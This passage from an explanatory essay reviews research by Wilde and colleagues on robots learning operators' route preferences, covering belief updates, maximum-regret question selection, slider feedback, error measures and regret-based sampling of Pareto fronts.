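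Corrections did not need to be perfect. The median error on new deliveries was 0.02 when simulated users always drew the best path and 0.03 when they drew a random improvement. The 0.02 comes from the same set-up as the 0.07 above, which suggests that results from 24 trials vary a good deal. Wilde and colleagues did not compare corrections with choices between paths, so it's unknown which would take less of a user's time. They call for a study with real users. Such a study could test whether people who misjudge detours when drawing rules can reliably draw better paths.

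Corrections don't help the participants who wanted to edit their rules, because this version has no rules to edit. At the end of his thesis, Wilde outlines a system that would show users two paths and let them choose one, correct one, or change the rules. The robot could still use earlier answers after a rule change, because it can recompute which of the new rules each old path breaks. If no weights could explain a correction, the robot would propose a new rule for the area the user corrected. Wilde notes that users might find the system unappealing if the proposed rules were much too large or too small, and that it would need a second user study.

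## How did the later methods choose which paths to show?

The 2018 method showed the first new path its search found, without checking whether another path would have been more informative. Wilde's later methods rank the possible questions. Many different weights lead to the same path, so a robot that tries to estimate the weights precisely may ask about differences that don't change its path.

In the example with two areas to avoid, P₀'s region fills most of the square of possible weights and P₁'s fills only about 9%, yet each stands for a single path. A robot that measures progress by how much of the square it has eliminated will focus far more on P₀'s region than one path deserves.

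### Belief instead of elimination

The 2019 method by Wilde and colleagues gives each equivalence region a probability, which represents the robot's belief that the user's true weights lie there. It also assumes a user accuracy p, the probability that an answer agrees with the assumed cost. p must be above 1/2, since otherwise the answers would be no better than chance.

After each answer, the robot checks which side of the resulting boundary each region lies on. It multiplies the belief in a region by p if the whole region agrees with the answer, by 1 − p if the whole region disagrees, and by 1/2 if the boundary runs through the region. Then it rescales the beliefs so that they add up to 1.

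Suppose the robot starts with a third of its belief on each of the three paths and assumes an accuracy of 0.85. The user picks P₁ over P₀. P₁'s region is consistent with this answer, P₀'s is not, and P₂'s lies on both sides of the boundary, so the beliefs become 57% for P₁, 33% for P₂ and 10% for P₀. If the user then picks P₂ over P₁, P₂ rises to 68%. If the user picks P₁ by mistake instead, P₂ falls to about 9% but can rise again after later answers, whereas the 2018 robot would have ruled it out permanently.

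Repeating a question helps too. If the user has compared the same two paths n times and picked the better one k times, the robot's belief in the better one, starting from even odds, is

1 / (1 + (p/(1 − p))ⁿ⁻²ᵏ).

With p = 0.85, three right answers out of four give a belief of 97%. Wilde and colleagues use this formula to prove that the belief in the user's region approaches 1 as the relevant comparisons accumulate. This holds even if the robot's estimate of the accuracy is wrong, as long as the estimate and the true value are both above 1/2.

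The proof treats errors as independent, and I would expect real errors to be less cooperative.

Someone who misreads the map will probably misread it again. Wilde and colleagues also mention operators whose preferences depend on the weekday, or who want the robot to avoid an area temporarily. The model doesn't include such reasons, so the robot treats the answers as noise. This keeps it from ruling out good paths too early, but it doesn't learn, for example, that an operator's preferences are different on Mondays.

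As in 2018, one of the two options is always the current path. For each possible alternative, the method calculates how much belief the user's answer would remove on average, before rescaling, and then shows the alternative that would remove the most.

Doing this exactly would require a list of all equivalence regions. Wilde proves that even counting them is #P-hard, which makes an efficient method very unlikely. The proof gives every connection on the map its own constraint. Setting the weights on a path's connections to zero and all other weights very high then makes that path the best one, so counting regions amounts to counting paths. In practice, the robot draws random weights, computes the best path for each, and works with the regions it finds. If the sample misses the user's best path, the robot cannot find it by asking more questions.

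### The comparison with volume removal

Wilde and colleagues compared their method with the one by Sadigh and colleagues, which chooses questions to remove as much volume as possible from the space of weights. They had to adapt it to choose from the same sampled paths and always show the current path. People had drawn the three specifications, which had 26, 41 and 52 constraints, but simulated users gave the answers.

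In the first experiment, the simulated users made errors in the way that Sadigh and colleagues assume, which if anything should favor volume removal. A trial converged once the robot placed more than half of its belief on the true weights. Across 180 trials, the robot converged within 30 questions in 70% of cases with the new method, which removes belief over regions, and in 40% with volume removal. The median belief in the true weights passed 0.5 at question 17 with the new method but never reached 0.2 with volume removal.

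When one answer in five was wrong, the success rates of both methods fell, to 42% and 20%. Overestimating or underestimating the user's accuracy by 0.1 made little difference. With an accuracy of 0.7 and 52 constraints, however, the robot made hardly any progress in 20 questions.

### Asking about the most expensive mistake

Counting paths instead of weights still doesn't account for how bad a mistake would be for the user. In the three-path example, every possible first question removes exactly half of the belief, whatever the user answers. The 2019 method therefore rates these questions equally, even though confusing P₀ with P₁ could be much worse for the user than confusing P₀ with P₂.

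Wilde, Kulić and Smith, in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret* (2020), choose questions by the size of the possible mistake. The *regret* of a path P under weights w is

r(P, w) = c(P, w) / c*(w)

where c*(w) is the cost of the best path for those weights. A regret of 1.25 means that the path costs 25% more than necessary. Under the user's true weights, regret minus 1 is the path error.

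The robot samples a set of weights and computes the best path for each. It then considers pairs of weights. If P is best for w_P and Q is best for w_Q, the pair's score is

b(w_P) · b(w_Q) · [r(P, w_Q) + r(Q, w_P)]

where b is the robot's current belief. The bracket adds up the two possible mistakes, driving P when Q is right and driving Q when P is right. Multiplying by the beliefs keeps the robot from asking about weights that the user's answers have made unlikely.

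Suppose the sample contains three equally likely sets of weights. P₁ is best for A = (0, 0), P₀ is best for B = (3, 3), and P₂ is best for C = (0.5, 3). Since the beliefs are equal, only the bracket matters.

| Weights | Paths | The two regrets | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | P₁ and P₀ | 10/8 and 8/4 | 3.25 |
| A and C | P₁ and P₂ | 7.5/6.5 and 6/4 | 2.65 |
| B and C | P₀ and P₂ | 8/6.5 and 9/8 | 2.36 |

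The robot asks about P₁ and P₀ first. If the user picks P₁ and the assumed accuracy is 0.85, the belief in B drops to 8%, while A and C rise to 46% each. The full scores are now 0.12, 0.56 and 0.09, so the robot asks about P₁ and P₂ next.

If the user picks P₂, the same pair still has the highest score, so the robot would ask the same question again. This makes sense under the model because a second answer counts as new evidence. A person would probably find the repetition odd and give the same answer as before.

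Unlike the earlier methods, this one doesn't keep the current path in every question. At the end, it averages the sampled weights by their estimated probability and returns the best path for that average. The user may never have seen that path, so the method no longer guarantees that the robot drives only routes that obey every rule or that the user has picked.

### How well regret worked

The comparison this time was with a 2019 method by Erdem Bıyık and colleagues, which picks the question expected to reduce the *entropy*, or uncertainty, of the weights the most. Wilde and colleagues ran both for ten questions in three simulated tasks, with 200 repetitions each:

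- In a driving task with four features, the two methods ended up about equally good. Regret had the lower path error between the second and eighth questions, although entropy learned the weights more accurately.
- With more features in the same driving task, entropy stalled after the sixth question at a median path error of about 0.05. Regret came close to zero by the eighth.
- In a factory-style task with 18 marked areas, regret found the best path in nearly all trials after five questions. Its mean error was about 0.05, against 0.15 for entropy after eight. (The thesis prints 0.5 for regret, which looks like a misprint, since it calls entropy's result the worse one.)

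The factory-style result is less impressive than it sounds because the robot had only 5 to 32 sampled paths to choose from, and five answers are enough in principle to tell 32 options apart.

Regret also led to questions that the simulated users answered more reliably. In the first driving task, they answered correctly 94% of the time with regret and 84% with entropy. Some advantage was likely, because these users erred mostly when two paths had similar costs, and regret favors pairs with very different costs. People may not find the same questions easy, since two routes can differ greatly in cost and still be hard to compare if one is slow and the other breaks six rules.

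Choosing a question took about 0.3 seconds with regret and 6 seconds with entropy. For every candidate question, the entropy method must calculate how each possible answer would change the estimate of the user's preferences, while the regret method needs only a few multiplications. Neither time includes computing the sampled paths beforehand, which Wilde calls a major hindrance in practice.

Choosing the best next question each time is provably close to the best possible plan for reducing entropy, but no such guarantee holds for maximum regret. Wilde considered using average regret, which would have restored the guarantee. But the average can be low even when a terrible path is still possible, and the reason for using regret was to rule out such paths. The guarantee for entropy also concerns uncertainty about the weights, so it guarantees little about the quality of the robot's path.

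### Does a good result carry over?

The two methods differ partly in how they measure error. Researchers had often used *weight error*, which depends on the angle between the learned and true weights, instead of path error. Weight error doesn't depend on a particular route or scene, so it might seem a better guide to how the robot will do elsewhere.

Wilde and colleagues tested this in the driving simulation. For each of 40 simulated users, they generated 200 estimates of the user's weights and measured both errors in one scene. Then they moved the other car to create five new scenes. Path error in the new scenes had a correlation of 0.92 with path error in the first scene, but only 0.28 with weight error.

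In the factory-style task, neither measure predicted anything. A driving feature such as speed matters in every scene, but a weight on the packing area matters only for deliveries that might pass through it, so a robot that has learned the user's preferences perfectly for one delivery may still not have learned them for the next. This is a good reason to ask about several deliveries, as in the study with people.

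Even the earlier driving correlation of 0.92 may owe a lot to the choice of scenes. In *Do we use the Right Measure?*, Wilde and Alonso-Mora (2023) repeated the comparison with many more combinations of users and scenes, using relative reward, a close counterpart of path error. Its average correlation between training and test scenes was 0.48 in driving, 0.44 in a navigation task and 0.80 for a robot arm serving drinks. Individual correlations in driving ranged from −0.57 to 0.90.

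They also prove that both kinds of measure can fail completely. Weights that are almost exactly right can still produce a path far worse than the best one, and a nearly perfect result in one scene guarantees nothing about the result in another. In one of their examples, two estimates are equally close to the user's weights, but which one gives the better path depends on the scene. They suggest testing on several scenes, perhaps chosen to be difficult.

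### Letting users say how much

A choice between two paths gives the robot at most one bit of information, however well it picks the pair. In *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021) replaced the choice with a slider. The user moves it toward the path they prefer, and moves it further if the preference is stronger.

In the error-free version of their model, the slider's position is proportional to the difference in cost between the paths until the slider reaches its end. For the user with weights (0.5, 3), P₀ costs 8 and P₁ costs 7.5. If the user chooses P₁, the robot can infer that w₁ + w₂ is at most 4. If the robot also had the user's scale, with the slider's full range representing a difference of 1.5, it could infer from a slider one third of the way toward P₁ that w₁ + w₂ is exactly 3.5. The slider answer narrows the possible weights to a line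 rather than to one side of a line. But people use sliders differently, so the robot has to learn each user's scale along with the weights and allow for imprecise placement.

In simulation, the slider beat a three-way choice that included "about equal", whichever method picked the questions. With maximum regret, the slider raised the learned behavior from 97% to 100% of the best achievable reward after 20 questions. Entropy-based questions gave the same improvement and more accurate weights, but the extra accuracy again made no difference to the final behavior.

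Wilde and colleagues then ran two online studies, in which 18 and 14 people taught a robot arm to serve a drink. After ten questions, the slider data predicted participants' answers to new questions significantly better than the choice data did. The new questions also used the slider, however, which may have favored the slider data. Participants rated choices as easier and did not find the slider significantly more expressive. How much they liked the path the robot had learned did not differ significantly between the two kinds of feedback.

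Wilde and colleagues consider the better learning worth the small loss in ease. The case for that trade-off is weaker if methods are judged by the path rather than the weights, as in the regret paper. But the groups were small, and the task may have been too simple to show a difference. Neither study used maximum regret to pick the questions, so they don't show how people would cope with questions chosen that way.

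### Which weights to sample

All of these methods depend on a sample of paths computed in advance. The 2020 regret method drew its weights uniformly, which brings back the original problem because many of the sampled weights may lead to the same path.

In an example with one rule, a robot can choose among three routes. The first takes 600 seconds and never breaks the rule, the second takes 360 seconds and breaks it once, and the third takes 300 seconds and breaks it three times. Travel time has weight a, violations have weight 1 − a, and the best route is the one with the lowest weighted sum. If the robot tries eleven evenly spaced values of a from 0 to 1, it finds the first route once and the third route ten times. It misses the second route, which many operators would probably prefer, because that route is best only when a is between about 0.004 and 0.032.

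*Regret-based Sampling of Pareto Fronts for Multi-Objective Robot Planning Problems* (Botros, Wilde and colleagues, 2024) uses regret, defined as a difference in cost rather than a ratio, to place the samples. The algorithm starts with weights that each count only one objective, then repeatedly adds the weights that the existing paths might serve worst.

With two objectives, those are the weights at which two neighboring paths have equal cost, because that is where a third path could improve on both the most. In the example, the first and third routes tie at a ≈ 0.01. On its third attempt, the planner uses this value and finds the second route.

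Because the true regret at untried weights is unknown, the algorithm uses an upper limit. A path's cost is a weighted sum of the objectives, so the lowest cost over all paths is a concave function of the weights. Between two sampled points, the lowest cost therefore can't fall below the straight line connecting them. The gap between that line and the cost of the known paths limits how much better an undiscovered path could be. With more objectives, planes replace the lines, and a linear program finds the largest gap.

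When it stops, the algorithm reports this limit for the whole set. If an operator's preferred trade-off isn't in the sample, the nearest available path can be worse by no more than this limit. Botros and colleagues also cover planners that don't always find the best path, and cases where some weights are more likely than others. But the limit applies only to the planning problem used to compute it, and a new start or destination may need a different sample. The method also relies on a weighted sum, so it misses the same compromise routes as the 2018 method.
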